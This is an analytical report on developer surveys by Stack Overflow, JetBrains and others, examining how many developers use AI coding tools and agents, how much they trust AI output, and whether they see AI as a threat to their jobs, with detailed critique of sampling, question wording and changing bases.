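# What software developers say about AI coding tools: surveys of use, trust and job threat

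## Who answers the surveys, and how many developers use AI

Many software developers now use AI coding tools to help write, test and maintain computer programs. The term covers any AI system used in software work, such as a chatbot that answers programming questions, an assistant that completes a line of code as the developer types, or an AI agent that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction. Much of the public evidence on how far these tools have spread comes from two yearly surveys, one run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, and the other by JetBrains, a company that makes software for writing code. Both ask developers whether they use AI. Stack Overflow has also asked whether they trust AI output and whether they think AI threatens their jobs.

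Stack Overflow has run its survey every year since 2011 and added questions about AI in 2023, when about 90,000 people responded. The survey is open to anyone, but the company recruited respondents for its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) mainly through its own channels, especially messages on the site. It kept 65,437 responses and discarded about 20,000, partly by using a question that checks whether respondents are paying attention. The count fell to 49,009 in 2025, and Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The 2026 survey was open for seven weeks, compared with about a month in 2024, so a shorter survey period does not explain the fall.

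JetBrains started its Developer Ecosystem Survey in 2017 and relies much more on advertising. For the *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), it bought ads on Google, Facebook, Reddit, the Chinese site Zhihu and other platforms, posted in its own channels and asked respondents to share the link. After removing suspicious responses, such as those filled in too fast, it had responses from 24,534 developers from 194 countries and regions. Both companies also run short "pulse surveys" of a smaller group between the yearly surveys.

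Each company has a commercial interest in the answers. Stack Overflow licenses its archive to AI developers and advertises it as "verified, technical knowledge to boost AI performance and trust". It also sells a knowledge product for companies' own AI systems. A finding that developers use AI heavily but doubt its output suits that business. JetBrains sells an AI assistant and a coding agent called Junie, and its posts about the survey results recommend them. These interests don't make the numbers false, but they do bear on which questions the companies ask and which results they put in the headline. Both companies release the individual answers so that others can recompute the results.

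### Self-selection, base and weighting

Both surveys have self-selected samples, meaning that respondents chose to take part rather than being drawn at random from all developers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 developers use AI, and AI users are twice as likely to answer a survey. If 100 users and 50 non-users respond, the survey shows 67% using AI, when the true figure is 50%. Getting more answers in the same way would still give 67%. A percentage also depends on its base, the group of respondents who were asked the question. If 60 of the 100 users use AI every day, that is 60% of users but 40% of all respondents.

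It is hard to tell whether Stack Overflow's sample overstates or understates AI use. In the public repository for its *Developer Survey*, the company calls its respondents "self-selecting and weighted toward already-engaged users". But AI is changing how developers engage with the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% reported visiting less for simple questions. Developers who now take every question to a chatbot may never see the invitation, in which case the survey would understate AI use, and by more each year.

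There are other signs that the 2026 respondents may differ from earlier ones. The share who work in an organisation of one person rose from 4% to 10% in a year, while the share who call themselves freelance, contracting or self-employed stayed about the same. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping people to set up alone, but a change in who answered could also explain the rise.

Even the company's own pages are unclear about which respondents a percentage covers. According to its overview of the 2026 results, 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day. The announcement breaks the figure down: 31% for four hours or more, 24% for two to four hours, and 26% for one to two. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the training firm Ardan Labs, describes the 31% as a share of daily AI users. So the 80% almost certainly covers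 only daily AI users, and the share among all respondents must be lower.

The number of people answering the AI questions has also fallen faster than the total number of respondents. In 2024, 93% of respondents answered the question on AI use, compared with 69% in 2025. In 2026, about 14,400 people, under half of the total, answered the question on how favourably they view AI at work. Some respondents may have left early or skipped questions, and the questionnaire may not have shown every question to everyone.

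JetBrains tries to correct the bias in its sample by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. It starts with respondents from general ads and referrals, because JetBrains customers are less overrepresented among them, and weights them so that each of 19 regions counts in proportion to its estimated number of developers. It then sets the share of students and unemployed people at 17% in every country. It uses this adjusted group to calculate how common each employment status and each of about 30 programming languages is in each region, along with the shares who use JetBrains products or have never heard of them. It then adds respondents from its own channels and from ads aimed at users of particular languages, and solves a system of more than 30 equations and inequalities to find weights that preserve those proportions in the enlarged sample.

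JetBrains also multiplied its customers' share of the weighted responses by 0.9, because they might still have been more willing than others to finish the questionnaire. If they made up 40% of the weighted sample, they would count as 36%. JetBrains does not explain in its methodology how it arrived at 0.9, and it acknowledges that some bias is likely to remain.

This kind of weighting can only correct for the traits it includes, and AI use is not one of them. If AI enthusiasts in a given country and language were more likely to click on the ad, the weights would not correct for that. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) explains that the ads for the January 2026 pulse survey described it as a survey about tools for work and did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics. This is probably the best protection in either series against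 self-selection by attitude to AI.

### Four measures of use

Press reports often conflate four measures. The table shows Stack Overflow's figures for each, as a share of respondents who answered the question.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 pulse surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use or plan to use AI tools | 70% | 76% | 84% | – |
| Use AI tools now | 44% | 62% | 79% | – |
| Use AI tools daily | – | – | 47% | 58% (February) |
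| Use AI agents at work | – | – | 31% | 59% (April) |

The combined figure in the first row tends to make the headlines, but it is the least informative. In 2023 it was 70%, and more than a third of those people had not started using AI. As they started, the combined figure rose by only 14 points over two years, while current use rose by 35 points. Treating the first row as a measure of use therefore overstates how common AI was in 2023 and understates how fast its use has grown since.

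The second row has a different flaw, which is that the answer options changed in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, the only answer for current use was "yes". Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) split that answer into daily, weekly, and "monthly or infrequently", and 13.7% chose the last. Some of those occasional users might have answered "no" a year earlier. If all of them had, the comparable figure for 2025 would be 65%, only slightly above the 62% of 2024. Growth in other surveys makes that implausible, but part of the 17-point rise may come from the new answer options.

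The share of developers who use AI daily is a better guide to working habits than the share who use it at all. The 58% daily-use figure for February 2026 comes from Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a pulse survey of almost 900 people about learning with AI, which the company designed with OpenAI. Both this survey and the yearly one found that developers early in their careers are more likely to use AI daily than experienced ones. The pulse survey put the shares at 68% and 56%, and the 2025 yearly survey put them at 56% and 47% among professionals.

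Agent use rose from 31% of nearly 32,000 respondents in 2025 to 59% of 1,100 respondents in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Chance alone would move a random sample of 1,100 by about three points either way, so the rise is far too large to be noise, though the two groups may have differed. Most of the growth was in daily use, which went from 14% to 37%.

The "no" answers in the two surveys do not match. In 2025, 38% said they did not use agents and had no plans to, and 14% said they used AI only to complete code or as a copilot. In the comparison chart, as Stack Overflow describes it, the 38% appear under "I use other AI-assisted technology" and the 14% under "I also do not use other AI-assisted technologies", which is roughly the reverse of what they answered. The comparison therefore cannot show whether outright non-users became more common.

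It is also uncertain what respondents mean by an agent. The 2025 questionnaire defined agents as autonomous software that works "with minimal to no direct human intervention". Yet in the April survey 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. Many people evidently count tools they supervise closely as agents.

### Why 2026 does not continue the series

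Two changes to the questionnaire make it difficult to add a 2026 column for the yearly survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) documents both changes. Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics, tracks this figure for professional developers only.

Through 2025, Stack Overflow asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they use or an option for using none. The new wording could lower the figure for AI use because it leaves out private projects, or raise it because a list of tools may remind people of a chatbot they would not otherwise have counted. Stack Overflow also dropped the answer "No, but I plan to soon", so the figure for developers who "use or plan to use" AI ends in 2025.

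Stack Overflow also stopped asking respondents whether they are developers by profession. Our World in Data instead uses respondents who "create code as a primary part of [their] job", and counts anyone who ticked at least one kind of tool as a user. This is a sensible adjustment, but the two groups still differ. A senior developer who now mostly manages others might be only in the old group, and a scientist who writes code all day might be only in the new one. The 2026 point on Our World in Data's chart is therefore better read as the start of a new series. Under the old definition, use among professionals rose from 63% in 2024 to 81% in 2025.

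Ardan Labs quotes Stack Overflow's 2026 results as showing that 83% of all respondents use AI, compared with 79% in 2025. Growth may be levelling off, which is plausible when so few non-users remain, but the four-point difference cannot establish this because the 2026 survey used a new question and a much smaller sample.

### JetBrains's figures

JetBrains found similar levels of general use. In its *The State of Developer Ecosystem 2025* (2025), 85% of developers regularly used AI tools for coding and development, and 62% relied on at least one coding assistant, agent or AI code editor. In the January 2026 pulse survey of more than 10,000 professional developers, 90% regularly used some AI tool at work and 74% had adopted a specialised tool, as opposed to a general chatbot. The two samples were recruited very differently but agree to within a few points for 2025, which is fairly good evidence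 that about four developers in five were using AI by then.

JetBrains and Stack Overflow report very different rates of agent use. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the first results from its 2026 ecosystem survey, which ran from May to July among more than 15,000 professional developers. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. In Stack Overflow's April survey, the corresponding figures were 50% and 37%. Stack Overflow's sample includes students and managers, but they do not explain the gap, because its full-stack developers, who work on all layers of an application, reported almost the same weekly use (51%).

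Timing explains some of the difference. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 18% of developers in JetBrains's January survey to 39% in its summer one. Geography may explain a little more. JetBrains sets quotas by region and finds the heaviest reliance on agents in East Asia, whereas the largest national groups in Stack Overflow's 2025 sample were Americans (20%), Germans (9%) and Indians (7%). The rest is probably due to what counts as an agent. JetBrains includes agents "in one form or another", and its 90% for agents alone is well above the 74% it had found months earlier for all specialised tools. Most developers seem to have been using agents by mid-2026, but it is much less certain that nine in ten did so every week.

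### What developers use the tools for

Many more developers use AI to write code and look things up than to run finished systems. In 2024, 82% of developers who used AI wrote code with it and 68% searched for answers, while 4.5% used it for deployment and monitoring (putting software into service and watching over it).

A widely quoted Stack Overflow figure from 2025 is that 76% did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. It covers only the 25,349 respondents who had ruled out AI for at least one task, so it overstates reluctance among respondents as a whole. Adding up the answers of everyone who rated deployment and monitoring gives about 65% with no plans to use AI for it and about 10% already using it. For writing code, the same calculation gives 24% with no plans and 47% already using AI.

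Also in 2025, 72% of respondents said that vibe coding, defined in the questionnaire as generating software from prompts to a language model, was not part of their professional work, and another 5% said so emphatically. Respondents answered in their own words, and Stack Overflow sorted the answers into categories. Almost half of respondents used AI tools every day, so many of those who said they didn't vibe code must have prompted a model regularly, perhaps for parts of a program rather than all of it.

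In 2026, developers who used AI mainly did so to generate code in areas they already knew (67%) and to debug (61%), according to Stack Overflow. Ardan Labs gives slightly higher figures for both, and adds that 58% wrote or improved tests with AI and 50% used it to understand an unfamiliar codebase. Only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the production systems customers depend on. The 2025 figure was 10%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2026 category includes troubleshooting and the percentage is of AI users only.

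For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked developers what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month was fully generated by agents, written with some AI assistance, or written with none. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%. They add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as 21–40% and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, so each figure is approximate. The figures also depend on respondents' memory. Individual developers varied widely. About 22% had agents write more than 80% of their code, while 23% fell into a group that still wrote about three quarters of it by hand. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code. Developers who mainly use C and C++ wrote the most by hand, 38% on average.

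## Whether developers trust AI output

A developer may use an AI tool every day and still doubt much of its output. A survey needs separate questions to find out whether developers believe the output is accurate, whether they like working with the tool, and whether they rely on its output after checking it. From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much respondents "trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" and how favourable they were towards using such tools in their work. In 2026 it added an answer for people who trust the output when they can check it.

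These attitudes can diverge widely within one person's answers. In a copy of the 2025 data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, one front-end developer uses AI daily and somewhat trusts its accuracy, but has an unfavourable view of using it. The only problem this person reported was becoming less confident in their own problem-solving. Another daily user has a very favourable view of AI but rates it as bad at complex tasks.

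Even so, trust in AI and use of it tend to go together. In *Survey Questions*, DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, asks separately how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. DORA calls the three "highly interrelated" and combines them into a single measure of AI adoption.

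The level of distrust reported also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024, 30% of those who answered Stack Overflow's trust question distrusted AI's accuracy. But when Stack Overflow asked what made AI tools challenging for their company or team, 66% chose a lack of trust in the output.

### The reported fall in trust

By the usual account, trust held steady from 2023 to 2024 and then dropped by ten points, while favourability fell every year.

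| As reported | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 27% | 31% | 46% |
| View AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% |

Stack Overflow (2025) called the latest of these figures an "all time low" for trust, although it had asked the question in only three yearly surveys. In VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025), a Stack Overflow researcher said the result was surprising because they had expected trust to grow as the technology improved.

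Some of the survey figures need correcting or explaining before they can be compared. When Stack Overflow (2023) announced its first AI results, it gave the share of developers who trusted AI as 48% in the headline and 42% in the text. The 42% matches Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), where 3% highly trusted AI's accuracy and 39% somewhat trusted it. *Developers* (Wright, 2023) reported that another 31% neither trusted nor distrusted it and 27% distrusted it. For 2024, the two distrust answers add up to 30.4%, so the reported 31% probably comes from adding rounded figures. For 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) lists four answers that add up to only 78.4%. The individual responses contain a fifth answer, so the missing 21.6% presumably neither trusted nor distrusted the output.

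Stack Overflow describes experienced developers as the most cautious, but they differed little from newer ones. In 2025, 2.5% of developers with ten or more years' experience highly trusted AI output and 20.7% highly distrusted it, compared with 3.0% and 17.5% of those with one to five years' experience. Trust varied far more by country. Among the ten countries with the most respondents to Stack Overflow's survey, it ranged from 56% in India and 41% in Ukraine to 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. A change in who responds can therefore move the overall figure even if no one's opinion changes. At these rates, replacing Indian respondents with German ones in 5% of the sample would lower overall trust by 1.7 points.

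The 2025 survey also asked developers which problems they had encountered with AI tools, and they could tick several. The most common, ticked by 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". Debugging AI-generated code was more time-consuming according to 45%, though the answer option did not specify a comparison. Only 4% had encountered no problems. The survey did not ask how often the problems occurred, so a developer who gets an almost-right answer once a month counts the same as one who gets ten a day. The 66% is a share of all respondents, including the 23.5% who ticked that they did not use AI regularly. If none of them also ticked "almost right", the share among regular users was 86%.

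Stack Overflow misreported some of these results. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) swaps two figures, giving 45% for almost-right answers and 66% for developers who spend more time fixing them. Stack Overflow's press release says three quarters of users "don't trust AI answers", but the question asked when respondents would still want a person's help in a future where AI can do most coding tasks. The 75% had ticked an option that almost anyone might tick, "When I don't trust AI's answers".

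### A change in who answered

The main problem with the reported fall in trust is that Stack Overflow asked different groups about trust in different years. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question on AI use, and 61.8% of them, or about 37,640, used AI. The trust question received 37,302 answers, 99% of that number. The number of trust answers also closely matches the number of AI users among professional developers, people learning to code and other people who write code, even though these groups' rates of use ranged from 53% to 63%. The 2024 questionnaire therefore almost certainly restricted the trust question to current users.

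In 2025, 33,244 people answered the trust question, almost as many as the 33,662 who answered the question on use. At least 6,800 of the roughly 7,200 people who said they did not use AI must therefore have answered the trust question. Stack Overflow reported the 2023 figure for a third group, people who used AI or planned to.

People who avoid AI probably trust it less than people who use it, so adding them to the base would lower the trust figure even if no user's opinion changed. This cannot explain the whole fall, however. If no non-user trusted AI in 2025, the 32.7% of respondents who trusted it were all users, who made up 78.5% of respondents. Trust among users would then be 32.7/78.5, or 41.7%, compared with 43.0% in 2024. Trust among users therefore fell by at least 1.3 points.

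The same reasoning applies to distrust. If all the non-users distrusted AI, they would account for 21.5 of the 45.7 percentage points, leaving 24.2 for users. Distrust among users would then be 24.2/78.5, or 30.8%, compared with 30.4% in 2024. These assumptions are extreme, since some non-users surely had no strong opinion about AI's accuracy. But without more information, the totals are compatible with either almost no change among users or a very large one.

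Stack Overflow has since published a figure that narrows the range. In 2025, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI. Given their sizes, these two groups account for 28.4 points of the 32.7% of respondents who trusted AI. The other 4.3 points came from non-users and occasional users, who used AI monthly or less. Trust among users was about 36% if those points all came from non-users, and about 42% if they all came from occasional users. Trust among users therefore fell by between one and seven points. The fall would be about four points if occasional users were half as likely as weekly users to trust AI.

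Part of that fall may come from new users rather than from users who lost trust. Use of AI had grown quickly since 2024, and people who adopt a tool late are likely to be more sceptical of it. Daily and weekly users made up 65% of respondents in 2025, close to the share for all users a year earlier. About 44% of these regular users trusted AI, compared with 43% of all users in 2024. The two groups were not the same people, and the 2024 group surely included some occasional users, but the typical regular user quite possibly trusted AI about as much in 2025 as in 2024.

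Answers to another question also suggest that confidence fell only slightly. Both surveys asked how well AI tools handle complex tasks, and in 2025 respondents could answer that they did not use AI for such tasks or did not know. Excluding the 17% who chose that answer, 36% rated the tools very good or "good, but not great", the same as in 2024. The share who rated them bad or very poor rose from 43% to 48%. The comparison is imperfect because some non-users may have given a rating anyway. In its commentary, Stack Overflow describes a drop from 35% to 29% in the share of professionals who thought AI struggled with complex tasks, but those are roughly the shares who rated it good.

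### Favourability has the same problem

The reported 12-point fall in favourability, from 71.9% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, could come almost entirely from a change in who answered the question. In 2024, 45,873 people answered it, close to the roughly 46,000 who used AI or planned to. The 2025 question went to nearly everyone, including the 16.2% who neither used AI nor planned to. If none of that 16.2% viewed AI favourably, favourability among the rest was 71.2% (59.7/83.8).

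The share of respondents with a very favourable view barely changed, from 23.6% to 22.9%, while the share with a very unfavourable view rose from 1.2% to 9.6%. Some users probably did turn against AI, but including people who had already rejected it would produce much the same pattern.

The table compares the 2024 figures with what can be worked out from the 2025 results for the equivalent group. That group is AI users for trust and distrust, and AI users plus people who planned to use AI for favourability.

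| | 2024 | 2025, all who answered | 2025, same kind of group as 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43.0% | 32.7% | 36–42% |
| Distrust | 30.4% | 45.7% | 31–58% |
| Favourable | 71.9% | 59.7% | 52–71% |
| Unfavourable | 6.4% | 20.4% | 5–24% |

The earlier fall in favourability, from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, is probably more reliable. Only 70% of respondents in 2023 used AI or planned to. If the 77% covered all respondents, nearly a quarter of those with no plans to use AI would have needed to view it favourably, so the question most likely went only to people who used AI or planned to, as in 2024. But that group had grown by 2024, and the people who joined it may have been less enthusiastic from the start.

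Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares 2024 with 2025 without mentioning the change of base. It reports that trust among people learning to code fell from 49.1% to 37.4%, and says that a new neutral option in 2025 affected the answers. But the 2024 results already include a neutral option, which 23.4% of learners chose. The change of base matters much more. In 2025, 73.3% of learners used AI, so trust among those users could have been as high as 51%, slightly above the 2024 figure. The published totals therefore do not show whether trust among learners who use AI fell or rose.

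Someone could replace these ranges with exact figures by splitting Stack Overflow's individual 2025 survey responses by AI use. Until then, the safest reading is that trust among AI users fell slightly in 2025 and that the ten-point drop mostly reflects a change in who answered.

### Where the "29%" comes from

Many accounts give the 2025 trust figure as 29% instead of 33%. The lower figure comes from Stack Overflow's blog post announcing the results, which describes trust falling "from 40% in previous years to just 29%". This appears to leave out respondents who answered "highly trust" and count only those who answered "somewhat trust", whose share was 39% in 2023, 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025. The 2025 share would normally round to 30%, so the decimal was probably just dropped.

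ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both figures, attributing the 29% to Stack Overflow's analysis and the 33% to its AI results. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put trust at about 30%, down from about 40% the year before. Leaving out the "highly trust" answers barely changes the size of the fall, because so few people chose them in either year. Comparing AI users with all respondents introduces a larger error.

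### A different question in 2026

In 2026, Stack Overflow replaced the scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with answer options about when respondents trust AI. It also asked about "output" without mentioning accuracy, and added AI agents to the question. Stack Overflow (2026) received 14,304 answers.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
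| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The first four rows add up to 87%, which Stack Overflow describes as the share with "some level of trust" and calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. The increase comes from a change in the question. A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, and tests every line, could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The new question also has no neutral answer, and only one that expresses general distrust. Respondents who would previously have chosen the middle of the scale had to pick a condition under which they trusted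 AI, and almost all the conditions count towards the 87%.

The 31% matches neither the 33% on the 2025 results page nor the 29% in the blog post. It could be the figure for developers with ten or more years' experience, 31.1% of whom trusted AI in 2025.

In 2025, Stack Overflow also found that 87% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. A developer could have this concern and still be among the 87% with some trust a year later.

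The new question shows more clearly how much developers will let AI do unchecked. Few trust it with important decisions, and 48% make their trust depend on easy verification. But the answers overlap. Someone who uses AI only for low-risk tasks and also checks the results had to choose one of the two, so 48% is a minimum for the share who care about verification. Stack Overflow obscures the difference between the two answers by describing the 48% as people who trust AI only for tasks that are both low-risk and easy to verify.

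Stack Overflow reports that 62% of respondents had a favourable view of AI tools in 2026, as did 71% of daily users, and presents this as an improvement that came with greater use. The rise from 60% is small, and the unfavourable share also rose slightly, from 20.4% to 21.5%. The share with a very favourable view rose more, from 23% to 32%. But the next answer down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people with a plainly positive view to choose the top answer.

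The group of people answering may also have changed again. Only 74 people answered Stack Overflow's trust question by saying they were unsure or did not use AI tools. That is far fewer than expected, since the figure Ardan Labs quotes for AI use implies that about 17% of respondents were non-users. Most non-users therefore seem to have skipped the question or never seen it. The favourability question received almost the same number of answers, so non-users may be missing there too. If they are, the result should be compared with favourability among users in 2025, which could have been anywhere from 49% to 76%, and it is unclear whether opinion improved.

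### Using AI without trusting it

Many developers use AI despite distrusting it, whichever respondents the trust figures are based on. Even if every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, at least 24% of all respondents both used and distrusted it. A smaller 2025 survey covered developers who use Solidity, a programming language for contracts that run on a blockchain. Of its 1,095 respondents, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, so at least 33% did both.

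Using a tool that is often wrong can make sense when requesting and checking code is much faster than writing it. Suppose a function takes an hour to write by hand, and ten minutes to request from an AI tool and check. If the tool gets it right half the time, and the developer writes it by hand otherwise, the average is 40 minutes, a third less than writing every function by hand. If requesting and checking took 40 minutes, the average would be 70 minutes, longer than writing by hand. Almost-right code is a particular nuisance because its mistakes take longer to find than those in code that plainly fails.

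## Whether developers see AI as a threat to their jobs

In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers, "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" They could answer yes, no or "I'm not sure". The question has no time frame and doesn't define "threat", so a developer who expects a pay cut and one who expects to be dismissed could both answer yes.

A developer can also answer "no" when asked whether AI threatens their current job and still be pessimistic about the profession. An engineer who has maintained a bank's payment system for twenty years might expect to keep that job until retirement, but also think that the bank will employ fewer developers, that it will stop hiring beginners, and that the remaining work will mostly be checking code written by AI. They might advise a student to choose another field.

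Stack Overflow's 2024 survey results suggest that many developers distinguish between AI's threat to their own job and its threat to other people's. Only 12% saw AI as a threat to their current job, but 34% included job replacement among the ethical issues around AI that mattered most to them. The two questions aren't equivalent, since people can care about something they consider unlikely.

### The answers in 2024 and 2025

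| Is AI a threat to your current job? | No | Not sure | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all who answered | 68.3% | 19.6% | 12.1% |
| 2024, professional developers | 69.6% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| 2024, people learning to code | 57.9% | 27.1% | 15.0% |
| 2024, other people who write code | 69.7% | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| 2025, probably all who answered | 63.6% | 21.3% | 15.0% |

The 2024 figures almost certainly cover only people who used AI. The question received 36,328 answers, about 97% of the number of AI users in the survey, and the two counts are nearly as close within each of the three groups.

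The learners' answers are hard to interpret because many people learning to code have no job in software. They may have been thinking of their current job, such as one in a shop, or of the programming job they hoped to get. This may be one reason so many were unsure.

For 2025, Stack Overflow announced that 64% saw no threat, down from 68%. The full split in the table comes from the company's October 2026 retrospective, which labels it, probably by mistake, as students' answers. The 63.6% who answered "no" matches the overall figure of 64%, whereas in 2024 learners were ten points below the overall figure. If the numbers were the students', learners would have become more confident about their jobs in the same year that professionals became clearly less confident. The individual responses could settle this, but until someone checks them, there is no reliable 2025 figure for learners.

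If the split covers everyone, the "no" answers fell by almost five points, with about three going to "yes" and two to "not sure". But Stack Overflow put other AI questions to non-users in 2025, and if it did so here too, the change in who was asked could explain the fall or hide a larger one. Non-users made up about a fifth of respondents, so the share of AI users who saw no threat could then have been anywhere from 54% to 81%. It was fairly safe to assume that non-users trusted AI less, but it is unclear whether they are more likely to see it as a threat. Someone who avoids AI because it writes bad code has little reason to fear it, while someone who avoids it out of resentment may fear it a great deal.

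In *Cracking the Code to Developer Satisfaction*, Kun analyzed individual responses from working professional developers with at least three years' experience and found that about 35% saw AI as a threat to their jobs or were unsure. In 2024, the figure for professionals at all levels of experience was 30%. This points to a real rise in concern, although Kun's group may include developers who don't use AI tools.

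Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, told the business newsletter Tech Brew that developers were becoming "a little bit more wary" and wondering which part of their job would change. Her reading is plausible, but it is about changes to the work, while the survey question was about a threat to the job. Many developers could have expected big changes and still answered "no".

The 2025 answers also predate the rapid spread of AI agents, and developers who have since watched an agent complete a whole task may answer differently.

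### Job satisfaction in 2026

Stack Overflow does not report the threat question in the work or AI sections of its 2026 results overview. The question may have been among the survey's 103, but the company had not yet released individual responses when it announced the results in October. For now, the series covers two years.

The overview reports job satisfaction under a heading that pairs it with AI. Of 18,876 respondents, 22% were happy at work, 45% were "complacent" and 33% were not happy. Stack Overflow suggests that "innovation and uncertainty" make it harder to feel comfortable in a job. However, these figures measure satisfaction, not fear of AI, and a developer may be unhappy for other reasons, such as a bad manager or a low salary.

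Earlier results also give little reason to use job satisfaction as a proxy for perceived threat. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), the share of developers who were happy at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, while the share who saw no threat from AI fell. The company attributed the rise in happiness to higher pay in some roles. The share who were happy at work in 2026, 22%, is below the 2025 figure but above that of 2024.

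Kun found that individual developers who saw no threat from AI were more satisfied with their jobs, and a statistical test indicated that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Kun suggests that worry about AI may lower satisfaction. But there could be another cause. A struggling employer, for example, could make its developers both unhappy and insecure about their jobs.

### Fear of layoffs and of having to change careers

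Two surveys from the summer of 2026 asked about worry more directly, though neither asked Stack Overflow's question. *State of Devs 2026* (2026), run by Devographics, which is best known for its surveys of web developers, had 5,463 respondents between July and September. It asked how likely it was that within five years "you will have to change careers due to reasons beyond your control". Of the 5,334 who answered, 26% considered it somewhat or very likely, 50% unlikely, and 24% thought it could go either way.

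This question is about leaving the career altogether, over a longer period than most people have in mind when they think about their current job. It does not mention AI, and poor health or a recession would also count as a reason beyond one's control. Miranda Heath, a researcher who wrote the survey's overview, describes AI as "quietly fuelling the uncertainty", but the answers cannot show how much of the worry comes from AI.

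A quarter of respondents had gone through a layoff at some point, and nearly one in ten had done so in the previous nine months. Almost half had experienced job insecurity, but that figure covers their whole career, so it doesn't show how secure they felt in 2026. The overview reports that 49% had a positive opinion of AI in general and 42% a negative one, though the published counts work out at 50% and 39%.

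The other survey comes from Lenny's Newsletter, a publication about product development and tech careers. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) asked, "How worried are you about being laid off in the next year?" About 41% were at least moderately worried, including 20% who were very or extremely worried, while 28% were not worried at all. The survey had 6,000 respondents, according to ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6,000 tech pros isn't losing their jobs* (2026). They included product managers, designers, researchers and founders, so the overall figures may not hold for software developers.

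Four in ten respondents were worried about layoffs, but most of them apparently expected a cause other than AI. When Segal and Rachitsky asked what concerned respondents about AI's effect on their careers, 22% chose losing their job to it. Far more chose having to do more work for the same pay (51%) or getting stuck at an unsustainable pace (46%). ZDNET's conclusion that tech workers' uncertainty "is not related to potential layoffs" is too strong, given how many were worried about them.

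The survey also gives direct evidence that developers and other tech workers can see AI changing their work without fearing for their jobs. Half of the respondents thought AI was replacing parts of their job to at least a moderate extent, but the correlation between this belief and worry about layoffs was only 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation this weak can hide opposite reactions, since some people may feel more secure once AI has taken over their tedious tasks, while others see the core of their role disappearing. Respondents who felt that AI had diminished them did worry more about layoffs than those who felt it had amplified them.

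Many of the same people were pessimistic about newcomers' prospects. Segal and Rachitsky asked how likely respondents were, from 0 to 10, to recommend "a career in your role to a friend starting out today". They report that 53% would steer a newcomer away, including a third of those who were optimistic about their own careers. One respondent late in their career said "I'll be safe" but did not expect to be able to hire or mentor new product managers.

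The 53% probably overstates how many would discourage a friend. Segal and Rachitsky describe the question as similar to a Net Promoter Score, a measure of customer loyalty that counts scores of 6 or lower as detractors. If they used the same cut-off, the 53% includes people who gave their career a 6 out of 10. Respondents also didn't have to give a reason, and exhaustion may have mattered as much as AI, since 56% reported significant burnout.

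Results from a European survey seem more optimistic because the question was different. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports that 82% of IT professionals in a survey by the job board DevITJobs, which had 15,729 responses, still considered learning to code worthwhile. Respondents could believe this and still advise against a career in software, because coding is useful in many other jobs. A job board also has an interest in people continuing to enter the field.

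### How developers see the job market

In a JetBrains survey run from April to June 2025, 61% of junior developers and 54% of senior developers considered their local job market challenging. The small gap suggests that beginners aren't the only ones struggling. Senior developers can feel safe in their current jobs and still expect trouble finding another, which the question about a threat to their current job would not measure.

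Answers varied at least as much by country. In Japan, 57% called the market favourable, while 66% in Canada called it challenging. AI coding tools are available in both countries, so local conditions such as the supply of developers and the state of the economy probably explain much of the difference.

JetBrains' *Life and work* (2025) compares regions by subtracting the share who find the job market challenging from the share who find it favourable. The scores are easy to map but hide how many people have no strong view. For example, a region where 40% are positive and 30% negative gets the same score as one where 15% are positive and 5% negative.

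None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The closest result is that 68% of developers expected employers to require proficiency in AI tools in the near future. Employers could require this and hire either more developers or fewer.

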